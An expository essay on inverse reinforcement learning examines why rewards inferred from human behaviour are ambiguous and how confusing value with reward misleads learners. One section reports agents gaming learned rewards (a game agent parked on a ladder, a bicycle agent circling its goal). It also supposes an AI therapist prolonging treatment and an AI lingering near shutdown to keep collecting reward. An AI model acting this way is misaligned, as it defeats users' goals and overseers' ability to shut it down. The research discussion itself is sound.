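The model used by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can express this distinction. They write the reward as R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the state, aᴴ is the human's action, aᴿ is the robot's action, and θ stands for what the human cares about. Because the two actions are separate inputs, the reward can give "the human bakes" a different weight from "the robot bakes". A reward that depends only on the state can make this distinction only if the state records who baked.

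The robot still has to find out which weights are right, and it can't learn this from demonstrations in a house without a robot. It could put a plate of ready-made cookies on the counter and see whether human24 bakes anyway. If the cookies are equally good, the eater compares 3 for taking one with 2 for baking and bakes with probability 0.27, while the baker compares 1 with 2 and bakes with probability 0.73. But if human24 is an eater who finds ready-made cookies disappointing and values them at 1, the probability of baking is also 0.73, and the robot would wrongly conclude that human24 enjoys the work. A better test is for the robot to offer to bake by human24's own recipe and see whether human24 lets it.

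## Route choice: different rewards that fit the same behaviour

Someone who bakes in order to eat and someone who bakes because they enjoy it behave the same way as long as nobody else can do the baking. Drivers can also take the same routes for different reasons, and route choice is IRL's greatest practical success.

### What the route studies measured

Ziebart and colleagues recorded the taxi drivers in Pittsburgh for 12 weeks and split the traces into about 13,000 trips. They discarded the 30 per cent or so that were too short, too circular or too noisy, and trained the model on a fifth of the rest. They then gave it the start and end of each of the remaining 7,403 trips and compared its most likely route with the driver's. The model's route matched the driver's for at least 90 per cent of the distance on 53 per cent of trips, compared with 43 per cent for the fastest route.

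The model used 22 route features, and the researchers expressed the learned penalties in seconds of driving. One penalty was a fixed 1.4 seconds for every road segment, which counts against routes made up of many short segments. Drivers probably mind something that tends to come with the boundaries between segments, such as junctions, rather than the boundaries themselves.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes Google's system, which covers a road network with 200 million states. The engineers trained it on 110 million trips and tested it on 10 million trips from different dates. The 16 to 24 per cent gain is in accuracy, the share of trips on which the route with the highest reward exactly matches the route driven. For cars worldwide, accuracy rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent, a relative gain of 15.9 per cent. The baseline was the fastest route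 with hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. The 24 per cent gain is for mopeds and other two-wheelers in a group of test cities, because Google had no worldwide data for those vehicles.

These are good results for a navigation app, but they are weaker evidence of what drivers want, partly because the trips come from people who had navigation switched on. Some of these drivers were presumably following the app, so their routes partly reflect what it already recommended.

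Almost all of the reward's 360 million parameters come from giving each link in the road network its own parameter. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a useful road as private property because of a gate that nobody ever closes. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model fitted their behaviour with a large positive reward on the gated stretch. That reward corrects a mistake in the map rather than reflecting a preference for the stretch. If somebody started closing the gate, the map's warning would become correct, but the reward would still cancel it. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on route and activity choice, describes more generally how the learned reward can absorb people's beliefs or the constraints they face when the model leaves something out of the state.

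### Why a perfect fit leaves the reward open

The Google paper concedes that its system will learn some rewards that don't reflect users' preferences, and attributes this to noisy and suboptimal demonstrations. Cleaner data would not be enough, however. Suppose an observer knows the exact probability of every choice in every state. Dividing one softmax probability by another cancels the sum they share, which leaves

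log(P(a | s) / P(a′ | s)) = beta × (Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′))

As Rawat and Rust point out, choices therefore reveal only differences between the values of actions in the same state. With beta at 1, human24's choices of 88 cookies and 12 apples imply that the cookie's value is about 2 higher than the apple's. Values of 2 for the cookie and 0 for the apple fit these choices, and so do 102 and 100.

That hardly matters at the counter, because nothing follows the snack. In a longer task, part of an action's value comes from the state it leads to, and the observer can't see the level of that state's value. So the observer can't tell how much of an action's appeal comes from its own reward and how much comes from what follows.

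Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count what is missing. With n states and k actions in each, a reward function contains n × k numbers. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent ones, and one number per state remains free. If we call that number h(s), then from any reward r that fits the behaviour we can build another that fits equally well:

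r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + gamma × E[h(s′)] − h(s)

E[h(s′)] is the average of h over the states the action might lead to. This is potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Programmers use it deliberately because a well-chosen h can speed up a learning program's training by providing hints along the way.

To see why behaviour doesn't change, suppose that shaping lowers the value of every state s by h(s). The new value of an action is then

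Q′(s, a) = r(s, a) + gamma × E[h(s′)] − h(s) + gamma × E[V(s′) − h(s′)] = Q(s, a) − h(s)

Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the softmax probabilities don't change, and the state's value falls by h(s), as supposed. Cao and colleagues prove that, for a noisily rational person in a fixed and known environment, no other rewards fit the behaviour. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends such results to more general states and actions, and adds that the rewards of actions the person never gets the chance to take can be anything. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that the ambiguity is "not a quirk of any particular estimator", so a better algorithm can't remove it.

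The log-probability reward from the first section is one of these. If h is the person's own value function V, the shaped reward becomes Q(s, a) − V(s), which under the softmax rule equals the log of the choice probability, divided by beta. With beta at 1, human24's cookie gets log 0.88 = −0.13 and the apple gets log 0.12 = −2.12. Every state has a value of zero under this reward, because the reward for acting now already includes everything the person expects later. Anyone can build this reward by counting choices, so a perfect fit isn't by itself evidence that a reward is the person's own.

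For some purposes, any reward that fits the behaviour will do. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that all such rewards give the same difference in value between any two policies, provided the transition probabilities and gamma stay the same. In the Google model, shaping can't change which route is best even if a bridge closes and some routes disappear. The model doesn't discount, and its rewards belong to moves from one road segment to the next, so shaping adds each segment's h when a driver enters it and subtracts it when the driver leaves. Every route between the same two points therefore gains the same amount, h(destination) − h(start). An app could recommend excellent routes with a reward that badly misstates how drivers feel about particular roads, and its accuracy would not reveal the error.

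### A locked door

Shaping does harm when an action stops leading where it used to. Suppose a robot is in the study, a cookie worth 1 is two steps away through the hall, and the discount factor gamma is 0.9. An IRL program has learned a reward from a person making this trip, and that reward is shaped by a function h that is 5 in the hall and 0 everywhere else.

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
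|---|---|---|
| Study towards hall | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| Hall to cookie | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4 |
| Discounted total | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9 |

The robot can also go round through the garden, which takes three steps and is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81 under either reward. It therefore goes through the hall whichever reward it has.

Now suppose somebody locks the hall door. Under the true reward, pushing at the door earns nothing, so the robot goes through the garden, which is worth 0.81. Under the shaped reward, "go towards the hall" still earns 4.5, because the program learned that value for that action in the study. The robot stays where it is and gets 4.5 each time it pushes. Pushing forever is worth 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45, so the robot never tries the garden.

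The failure depends on how the program stored the reward. If it had stored the bonus as a reward for arriving in the hall, a push that leaves the robot in the study would earn 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, and the robot would go round. But the door was always open during the demonstrations, so every attempt to enter the hall succeeded, and the demonstrations fit a reward for trying to enter just as well as a reward for arriving.

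Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, produced much the same failure in a simulated maze. During training, the agent had to go round the left side of a wall to reach its goal, but for the test they moved the opening to the right. Methods that learned a reward for each state and action, and a method that copied the policy, led the agent back to the old path, which was now blocked.

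Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has seldom changed it, so past behaviour offers little direct evidence of what a tax cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which economists estimated Danish car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then simulated their choices under others. The economists forecast that a lower tax on cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most people better off. Such a forecast can depend on which of the rewards that fit the behaviour the economists picked, although Rawat and Rust note that some forecasts are the same for all of those rewards.

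### Knowing the reward of one action

Economists traditionally pick a reward by assuming they already know part of it. In each state they choose an anchor action, usually doing nothing or keeping things as they are, and fix its reward, often at zero.

In the house, the anchor could be waiting, which leaves the person in the same room. If h is 5 in the hall, shaping changes the reward for waiting there to 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5. Knowing that waiting there is worth 0 therefore rules out an h of 5, and the same calculation rules out any h except 0. If we know that waiting is worth 0 in every room, only the true reward is left.

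Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", and the example shows how large the resulting errors can be. Suppose the hall is draughty, so that waiting there is really worth −0.5, but we assume it is worth 0. The only h that fits this assumption is −5. The step towards the hall then appears to be worth −4.5, and the step from the hall to the cookie appears to be worth 6. An error of 0.5 in the value of waiting has produced errors of 4.5 and 5 in the values of these steps. The inferred rewards still fit the person's behaviour perfectly, so the error can't be detected from the data. With a gamma closer to 1, the error would be magnified more.

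*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows that the known quantity can also be the average reward over actions in each state, rather than the reward of a single action. For example, a hospital with good records might know how patients in each condition fare on average under standard care, and could use that to fix the level of the reward. This seems safer than assuming that some action has zero reward, because it relies on measured outcomes, but few people keep such records for everyday routes, such as those through their own hallways.

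### Watching the same reward in different places

Another remedy is to watch the person after somebody has locked the door. If they go round through the garden, a reward that predicts they will keep pushing the door is wrong. Cao and colleagues proved a formal version of this idea. Suppose an observer knows the exact policies of two noisily rational agents who have the same reward but different transition probabilities or discount factors. If the two situations differ enough, at most one reward fits both policies, up to adding a constant to every reward, which makes no action better than another.

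"Differ enough" has an exact meaning. A change to the reward escapes notice in the first situation if it amounts to shaping there, with some function w in the role of h. It escapes notice in both only if it also amounts to shaping in the second, perhaps with a different function w̃:

gamma × E[w(s′)] − w(s) = gammã × Ẽ[w̃(s′)] − w̃(s), for every state and action

The tildes mark the second situation. The two situations differ enough if this equation can hold only when w or w̃ has the same value in every state. With n states and k actions there are n × k equations for 2n unknowns, so reasonably varied actions are usually enough. A second house that differs only in its carpets does not differ enough, because the same w works in both.

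A difference in patience can help tell the two rewards apart without any change to the house. Suppose a second person has the same reward but a gamma of 0.5. Under the true reward, the hall route is worth 0.5 to them and the garden route 0.25. Under the shaped reward from the table, the hall route is worth 4.5 + 0.5 × (−4) = 2.5 and the garden route still 0.25. With a softmax over the two routes and beta at 1, this person chooses the hall 56 per cent of the time under the true reward and 90 per cent under the shaped one, a difference that is easy to detect. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions under which two such people are enough.

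The hardest assumption to meet is that the reward is the same in both situations. Two people in two houses probably don't want exactly the same things, and even one person may feel differently about the garden in January. The theorem offers a partial check on this assumption, because two unrelated policies may fit no shared reward. It also assumes that the observer knows both discount factors, how noisy the choices are, and the exact policies. Cao and colleagues warn that when the equations only just have a unique solution, as they may when the two situations are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated probabilities can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

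### Separating the reward from the shaping

Fu and colleagues tried to get a portable reward from a single environment by giving the shaping somewhere else to go. In their method, adversarial IRL, one program learns a policy and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell its moves from the expert's. The discriminator scores each move by

f(s, s′) = g(s) + gamma × h(s′) − h(s)

where g and h are separate neural networks. It estimates the probability that the move came from the expert as exp(f) / (exp(f) + P(a | s)), where P(a | s) is the probability of the move under the learned policy. The policy then trains to produce moves that the discriminator takes for the expert's, and the two alternate until it can't tell them apart. At that point the researchers discard h and keep g as the reward.

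Because g is restricted to depend only on the state, it gives the same reward in the study whatever the robot does there, so it can't include a bonus for pushing towards the hall. Fu and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment g equals the true reward up to a constant, provided that the true reward also depends only on the state and that all the states are linked. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links joins them. If a robot has to move one square at a time on a chessboard, the squares aren't all linked, since from a white square it can reach only black ones, and the other way round. One could then raise the reward of all the black squares and lower that of the white ones without changing what the robot does. Letting the robot stand still links the two colours and removes the problem.

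The researchers tested the method on a simulated four-legged "ant". A program trained on a known reward for running forwards supplied the demonstrations, so they could check the result against the true reward. They then shrank and disabled the ant's two front legs and trained a new policy on the learned reward. The ant turned to face forwards and crawled with its hind legs, scoring 130.3 on the true reward. A policy copied from the healthy ant scored −58.8 and made no progress. A policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5, so the learned reward was good enough to get the ant moving in the right direction, but it produced less than half the attainable score.

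That number may also be hard to reproduce. *f-IRL* (2020) repeats the test with its own method, which also gets the disabled ant crawling, but reports that adversarial IRL did not reach its published performance. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) investigates how much recovering a portable reward depends on the environment and on the algorithm that trains the policy, which suggests that the form of the discriminator is not the only factor.

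Restricting the reward to states is also awkward when the subject is a person. Fu and colleagues had a good reason for the restriction, because they prove that only a state-only reward can be right under every possible set of transition probabilities. Such a reward is adequate for an ant that only has to move forwards, but it leaves out the baker's pleasure in baking unless the state records who did the baking.

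### Choosing where to watch

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that an experimenter who can rearrange a maze at will needs only a small number of arrangements to remove all the ambiguity about the agent's reward that such experiments can remove. This result assumes that the experimenter sees the agent's whole policy in each arrangement. Real demonstrations are only samples of a policy, and they take people time to provide.

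*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) deals with that more realistic case. The learner has a fixed list of environments, such as the settings of a driving simulator, and can ask an expert for a demonstration in any of them. It first goes through the list until it has a usable estimate of the reward. It then picks the environment where a demonstration would most reduce its uncertainty about the parts of the reward that affect behaviour somewhere on the list.

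Their guarantee concerns how much true reward one loses by acting on the learned reward. With high probability, the loss in the worst environment on the list roughly halves each time the total number of demonstrations doubles. A longer list lengthens the first phase but doesn't slow this rate. In an environment that isn't on the list, aspects of the reward that have no effect on behaviour in any listed environment may matter, causing a further loss that no number of demonstrations removes. For example, someone who has only watched people in houses with open doors can't remove this loss by watching more people in such houses.

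In one experiment, the learner could choose among 100 random mazes with up to three reachable goals. A version that skipped the first phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did after 100. The version with the guarantee needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up with the version that skipped the first phase, so the theory currently requires more caution than these mazes needed. The learner often chose unsolvable mazes. When walls block every goal but leave room to move, the expert wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable squares are equally good.

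Another experiment used sets of ten randomly generated environments and tested the results in 1,000 new ones. When the ten environments differed irregularly, the worst loss, multiplied by 100, was 12.6 for active choice without the first phase and 19.6 for taking the environments in turn. IRL in a single environment lost 24.4, more than the 20.0 lost by copying the expert's actions in a single environment. A reward learned in a single environment therefore lacked the advantage over copying that is supposed to justify inferring a reward.

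All the experts in these experiments were programs that chose by the softmax rule with a beta the learner knew, and their rewards were weighted sums of known features. If the assumed beta is wrong, the guarantee still holds, but with an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal. A person may depart from the rule in ways that no single beta describes, and no collection of mazes can show what someone wants if we know nothing about how they pursue it.

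## Vegetables over ice cream: means mistaken for ends

People look ahead when they choose, so a choice reflects both how much someone likes a thing and what they expect it to lead to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) illustrates the resulting problem with Alice, whose AI assistant learns what she likes by watching her choices. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, in which case the assistant should cook them more often. Or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case it should look for a healthier ice cream. Eating vegetables is a terminal goal in the first case, because Alice wants it for its own sake, and an instrumental goal in the second, because she wants it only for what it leads to.

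Alice's choices at the table can be the same in both cases. Suppose vegetables are worth 2 to her and ice cream 0, based only on taste. With beta at 1, she chooses vegetables 88 per cent of the time. Now suppose ice cream is worth 1 and vegetables 0 while she is eating, but she expects vegetables to add 3 in later health. Vegetables are still ahead by 2, so she still chooses them 88 per cent of the time. If the assistant then finds an ice cream that is as healthy as vegetables, she still prefers vegetables by 2 in the first case, but prefers the new ice cream by 4 to 3 in the second.

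### What a chosen clip reveals

The standard method of learning from comparisons leaves no room for the second Alice. It scores each clip of a robot by adding up the rewards of the states in it:

standard score = r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_T)

The two scores then go into the two-option softmax, with beta at 1. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, argue that people also consider what will happen after the clip ends. In chess, a clip that ends with the capture of the opponent's queen contains no win, so its standard score is 0 for a player who cares only about winning. Most players would still choose it over a clip in which nothing happens. Marklund and Van Roy therefore replace the reward of the last state with its value, which includes everything the person expects from there on:

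bootstrapped return = r(s₀) + … + r(s_T−1) + V(s_T)

Some evidence suggests that people look beyond the end of a clip. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) reports that a related formula, which also includes what happens after the clip, fits a set of human comparisons better than the standard score does.

If people choose by bootstrapped return and the algorithm assumes the standard score, it learns the wrong reward function. Suppose each comparison shows two single steps from the same state s₀, one arriving at s₁ and the other at s₁′. The reward of s₀ is in both scores and cancels. The person's choice then depends on V(s₁) − V(s₁′), while the algorithm predicts it from r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₁′), where r̂ is the reward it is learning. To predict the choices correctly, r̂ must differ between the two states by the same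 amount as V. Marklund and colleagues prove that if a chain of such comparisons joins all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. The predictions are then perfect, so the error can't be detected from the data. With longer clips, the algorithm learns some mixture of reward and value.

### Stuck halfway

This mistake can lead to the worst possible result, even though a robot rewarded for reaching valuable states might seem likely to make progress the way a person would. Marklund and colleagues show this in a small example with three states and two actions. The final reward, which they call M, is 20 here.

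| State | Reward | If the robot moves | If the robot stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | Reaches the instrumental state with probability 0.01, otherwise remains | Remains |
| Instrumental | −1 | Reaches the terminal state | Remains |
| Terminal | 20 | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state |

The aim is to maximise the average reward per step, and the right policy is always to move. The robot then spends 100 steps on average in the common state, one in the instrumental state and one in the terminal state. It earns 19 every 102 steps, or 0.19 per step.

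Now suppose the robot pursues a proxy in place of the true reward, and the proxy is correct except that it gives 1 in the instrumental state. Under the proxy, going round the full circuit earns 21 every 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 1 per step. The best policy for the proxy is therefore to go to that state and stay there, which earns a true reward of −1 per step, and no policy does worse. Marklund and colleagues give a condition which implies that any proxy reward above 0.2 in the instrumental state has this effect.

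The standard method would make a much larger error with a person who chooses by bootstrapped return. Because the task never ends and future rewards are not discounted, Marklund and colleagues measure value as the total by which future rewards exceed the average. If we set the value of the common state to 0, the instrumental state has a value of 18.6 and the terminal state 19.8. The instrumental state is unpleasant, but its value is nearly as high as the prize's because it is only one step away. A robot that treats these values as rewards gets 18.6 per step by staying in the instrumental state and only 0.38 per step by completing the circuit.

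For partial mistakes, they define a degree of conflation, here called c. A proxy has degree c if, after rescaling and adding a constant, it equals (1 − c) × reward + c × value. The proxy that gives 1 in the instrumental state has a c of about 0.10, and anything above about 0.06 traps the robot. The threshold is roughly 1/M plus the chance of leaving the common state, so a bigger prize M or a longer wait lowers it. With a prize of 300 and a chance of 0.005, a proxy that is 1 per cent value and 99 per cent reward already fails. Their main theorem is that for any c above zero, a large enough M and a small enough chance of leaving the common state produce the worst outcome.

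Only a robot that plans ahead falls into this trap. A robot that compares just the states it could be in at the next step moves on from the instrumental state, since 19.8 is more than 18.6. Choosing the next step by value is correct, and the error comes from adding up value over many steps. This may partly protect chatbots. Knox and colleagues point out that the usual way of fine-tuning language models on human comparisons in effect sets gamma to 0, because it scores each answer by itself. A model trained to maximise its total score over a long conversation would not have that protection.

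### Ladders, therapists and off switches

According to Marklund and colleagues, the failure requires an environment with two kinds of state. The first kind has high reward, but the robot can't visit it often. The second has high value and the robot can visit it often, but its reward is well below average. Alice's vegetables probably fit only the second description. If the assistant serves them at every meal, Alice will be healthy but miserable.

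The video game *Montezuma's Revenge* meets both conditions. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key and can then complete the level, which ends the game. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained programs on Atari games with rewards learned from human feedback, and these rewards were often high where the true reward was still to come. The program playing *Montezuma's Revenge* climbed to the top rung of the ladder and stayed there. Rewards that engineers write by hand can cause the same problem. In a 1998 study, a program rewarded for steering a bicycle closer to its goal learned to circle the goal without ever arriving.

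The other examples are hypothetical. In one, an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder learns from choices between transcripts of professional sessions. In the usual treatment, a patient resists washing their hands for perhaps a minute, then for longer and longer. The AI might learn that a minute of resistance is good in itself. It would then get more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely than by curing the patient, who would stop coming. Marklund and colleagues admit that a well-meaning company would notice and fix this, but they expect the AI might then pursue some other intermediate goal.

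The last example is an AI whose user wants it to shut down. If the AI gets reward for steps towards shutting down, it may stay on to keep collecting that reward. This can happen only if the AI can repeat those steps or linger in a nearly-shut-down state, like the top rung of the ladder. This differs from the more familiar worry that an AI will resist being switched off because it needs to be running to achieve its other goals.

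The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues define the blend as exact, with the same c in every state. They expect this definition to be too strict for real learned rewards, although they think anticipation heavily influences those rewards. The game shows that robots can get stuck this way, but we don't know how common it is.

### Inverse reinforcement learning already looks ahead

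Alice's assistant mistakes a means for an end because the standard score doesn't count what happens afterwards. IRL proper uses Q(s, a), which includes the value of wherever an action leads, so it need not treat a means as an end. Suppose an observer watches a person act in the three-state example instead of asking about clips. Under the true reward, staying in the instrumental state for another step loses 1, plus another 0.19 because it delays everything else by a step. With beta at 1, the person moves on 77 per cent of the time. Under the proxy that gives a reward of 1 there, moving on gains 19 at the next step but then forgoes 1 per step during the 100-step wait, a net loss of 81. The probability of moving on under the proxy is about exp(−81), so seeing the person move on once is enough to reject the proxy.

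IRL can still assign reward to a means, because the shaped rewards from the last section fit the same behaviour. But without discounting, shaping adds no reward for staying in the instrumental state, so the robot has no reason to stop there.

The same failure occurs when the observer is wrong about how far ahead the person looks. If the observer sets gamma to 0, Q(s, a) is just R(s, a), and the observer mistakes Alice's concern for her health for a taste for vegetables. A less extreme error can mislead the observer almost as much. Suppose the second Alice has a gamma of 0.9, and the health benefit is worth 8.6 but arrives ten steps after the meal. At the time of the meal it is worth 0.9¹⁰ × 8.6 = 3, as before. An observer who knows the benefit is worth 8.6 but assumes a gamma of 0.5 thinks it is worth less than 0.01 at the time of the meal. To explain her choices, the observer has to conclude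 that she values the taste of vegetables about 2 more than that of ice cream, when she actually values it 1 less.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves in general that if shaping doesn't change the behaviour a choice rule predicts, as with the softmax, then any error in gamma removes the guarantee that the learned reward has the right best policies. The only exception is an environment where actions don't affect what happens next. The paper presumes that a nearly correct gamma would give a nearly correct reward, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that a small error in gamma doesn't guarantee a small error in the reward. These are worst-case results, and typical errors may be smaller.

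An observer can sometimes detect a wrong discount factor. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, consider experts who share a reward but look ahead by different amounts, as intensive care teams may when they decide how soon to take patients off a ventilator. If the observer assumes the wrong discount factors, either no reward reproduces the experts' behaviour, or only one does (up to a constant) and it may be false. In their experiments with more than two experts, only a small set of discount factors fit the behaviour. The observer can then infer both the reward and the discount factors, provided that the experts do want the same thing.

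Even the right gamma doesn't help much if the record ends before the reward arrives. In an essay on the pitfalls of IRL, Steinhardt and Evans point out that most data on human behaviour consist of short snapshots of many people. When a company follows one person for years, it usually sees only what they do online. It may have a record of a student reading course notes most days, but not of the exam or the internship that followed.

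Steinhardt and Evans also imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict every day correctly, but a few small errors about how the tasks lead to the goal would bring it below 99 per cent. An algorithm that selects for accurate prediction would then choose the wrong model. They find it reasonable to object that the right model should also predict the details better, since people study differently when they have an exam to pass. But they note that in language modelling, models that treated a sentence as a string of words had predicted the next word better than models built on its grammar. Rohin Shah, who republished the essay, remarks that short records would not be a problem if the observer had the person's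 entire policy.

### Learning reward and value separately

If people choose by bootstrapped return, the obvious remedy is to fit that formula with both r and V unknown. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works in principle. If some r and V reproduce a person's preferences between all possible clips, then r alone ranks long-run outcomes as the person does. The proof assumes that people compare clips by imagining how each would continue, and that where a clip ends affects the imagined future only temporarily.

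An observer can distinguish a state's reward from its value because a state in the middle of a clip contributes its reward, while the last state contributes its value. In the three-state example, one clip might show the robot waiting for three steps in the instrumental state and ending there, and another might show it waiting for three steps in the common state and then moving to the instrumental state. Both clips end in the same state, so its value cancels. The remaining rewards total −3 for the first clip and 0 for the second, so the person prefers the second with probability 0.95. Under the proxy that gives a reward of 1 in the instrumental state, that probability would be 0.05.

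Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a five-by-five grid where the only reward was in one corner. They simulated two people who wanted the same thing but had different beliefs. One of them believed that the robot could leave through one wall and come back in through the opposite one. The method recovered the shared reward from either person's choices. With pairs of clips that ended in different states, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range of the rewards. Pairs that ended in the same state made learning faster, especially when values were large. However, 15,000 comparisons is a lot for a grid of only 25 squares, and the simulated people chose by exactly the formula that the algorithm assumed. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, adds that a person may attach rewards to states as they see them, which may not be the states in the robot's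 model.

Knox and colleagues use a different formula, in which people judge a clip by how far it falls short of the best the robot could have done. They imagine two clips, each with a reward of −1 per step and a total of −2. In one, the robot takes the best route towards its goal. In the other, it goes the wrong way and ends up 4 worse off than it could have been. Both clips get the same standard score, although most of us would prefer the first. Their formula adds up the advantage of each action, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is 0 for the best action and negative for any other.

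If people choose this way, the standard method learns the advantage instead of the value, which is much safer. In the three-state example, staying in the instrumental state has an advantage of −1.19 and moving on has an advantage of 0, so the robot moves on. Knox and colleagues prove that the exact advantage always preserves the best policies. A learned approximation may not, because small errors can give a loop of states a positive total advantage, which the robot may repeat forever.

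In a world without chance, the two formulas differ only by the value of the starting state, which the advantage formula subtracts. Shaping a reward with a function h changes a clip's bootstrapped return by −h(s₀), so comparing clips that start in different states can reveal that a reward is shaped. Marklund and Van Roy suggest that adding another unknown term for the starting state could cover both kinds of chooser. But that term could absorb −h(s₀), and the observer again could not tell a reward from its shaped versions.

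Engineers can avoid some of this by showing people complete episodes, though for Alice a complete episode would cover several decades of dinners. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the advantage formula and the standard score agree when two clips start in the same state, run until the task is over and involve no chance. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole trajectories for this reason, though this makes it harder to tell which part of a trajectory made the difference.

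An algorithm can also take the future into account without learning a reward. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, assume that people add up the rewards in a clip and then estimate how well the robot would do if it carried on in the same way. Their algorithm uses people's comparisons of clips to improve the robot's policy directly, and it did better than competing algorithms in most tests on simulated robots and a language model. A better policy may be all an engineer needs, but it contains no separate record of whether Alice likes vegetables.

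### Why human24 wants the cookie

PhilGoetz complained that "human wants cookie" leaves out the reasons for wanting it. A robot that learns r and V separately can recover part of the reason, namely whether human24 likes having a cookie or expects something from it. But V is a single number for each state, so it doesn't identify what human24 expects. The robot has to work that out from the rewards of other states and a model of which states lead to which.

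de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes to represent these connections explicitly. If Miriam values not having the flu and believes that a vaccine helps, we can infer that she values being vaccinated, even if we have never seen her near a clinic. If we do see her getting a flu shot, we can reason in the other direction. The value of an outcome o is its own reward plus the difference it makes to other outcomes:

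V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

The impact of o on x is the expected value of whether x happens if o occurs, minus the same expected value if o does not. Suppose that being hungry this afternoon is worth −4 to human24 and not being hungry is worth 0. Human24 believes that a cookie cuts the chance of hunger from 0.6 to 0.1 and that an apple makes no difference. The cookie's impact is 0.5 × 4 = 2. If human24 doesn't care about the taste, the cookie's total value is also 2, the value we have used so far. In that case the robot should offer a bowl of soup that removes the hunger entirely, because it is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. But if human24 wants the cookie only for its taste, soup is no substitute.

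The proposal is attractive mainly because it extends to things nobody has demonstrated. De Font-Reaulx has never seen Emmanuel Macron's cousin react to a scorpion, but is confident that the cousin would not want one in the bedroom tonight, because it would threaten other things that almost everyone values. People care about far more outcomes than they will ever get to act on, so a robot can't wait for a demonstration of each.

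de Font-Reaulx also accuses IRL of confusing reward with value. An IRL program that sees Miriam choose a vaccine might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. The charge is fair if the program's world model ends at the clinic. If the model includes the flu and how vaccines affect it, then Q(s, a) already gives the vaccine credit for preventing illness. de Font-Reaulx grants that reinforcement learning has the basic tools for this in its world models, so much of the disagreement is about what engineers should put into them.

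Neither the formula nor a better world model shows how much of the cookie's value comes from its taste. The formula adds the value of taste to the value of preventing hunger, so a cookie worth 2 could be 2 for taste and 0 for hunger, or the reverse. General knowledge about people helps, and so does watching human24 straight after lunch, when a cookie can't prevent hunger. If hunger was the reason, human24 should be indifferent between the cookie and the apple, and if taste was the reason, human24 should still take the cookie 88 per cent of the time. But human24 might also take a cookie after lunch out of habit, without enjoying it or expecting anything from it, and the formula has no term for habit.

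## The short-sighted walker: errors mistaken for wishes

Noisy rationality allows only for random mistakes, but people who take cookies out of habit or plan too few steps ahead make the same mistakes repeatedly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, illustrate the planning mistake with someone crossing a frozen lake, drawn as a five-by-five grid. Falling into a hole carries a penalty of 10, and two of the squares hold rewards between 0 and 4. The walker chooses a direction but slips sideways one time in five.

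In one example, the walker sees at most four steps ahead. It can see the reward at the bottom of the grid but not the one at the top, so it heads for the bottom. A noisily rational person would probably do this only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one. An observer who assumes the walker is noisily rational therefore concludes that the top reward is worth little more than the bottom one, whatever its real value.

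### Why more walks don't help

Suppose the nearby reward is 1, the distant one is 4, and beta is 1, and ignore slipping and discounting. A person who sees both rewards goes to the nearby one with probability exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(4)), or 0.05. The short-sighted walker sees only the nearby reward and compares 1 with 0, so the probability is exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(0)), or 0.73. The rest of the time, this walker wanders the other way and comes across the distant reward.

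The observer knows that the nearby reward is 1 and starts by giving five possible values of the distant one equal probability.

| Distant reward | At the start | After one walk to the nearby reward | After 100 walks, 73 of them to the nearby reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.99998 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.00002 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.16 | almost 0 |
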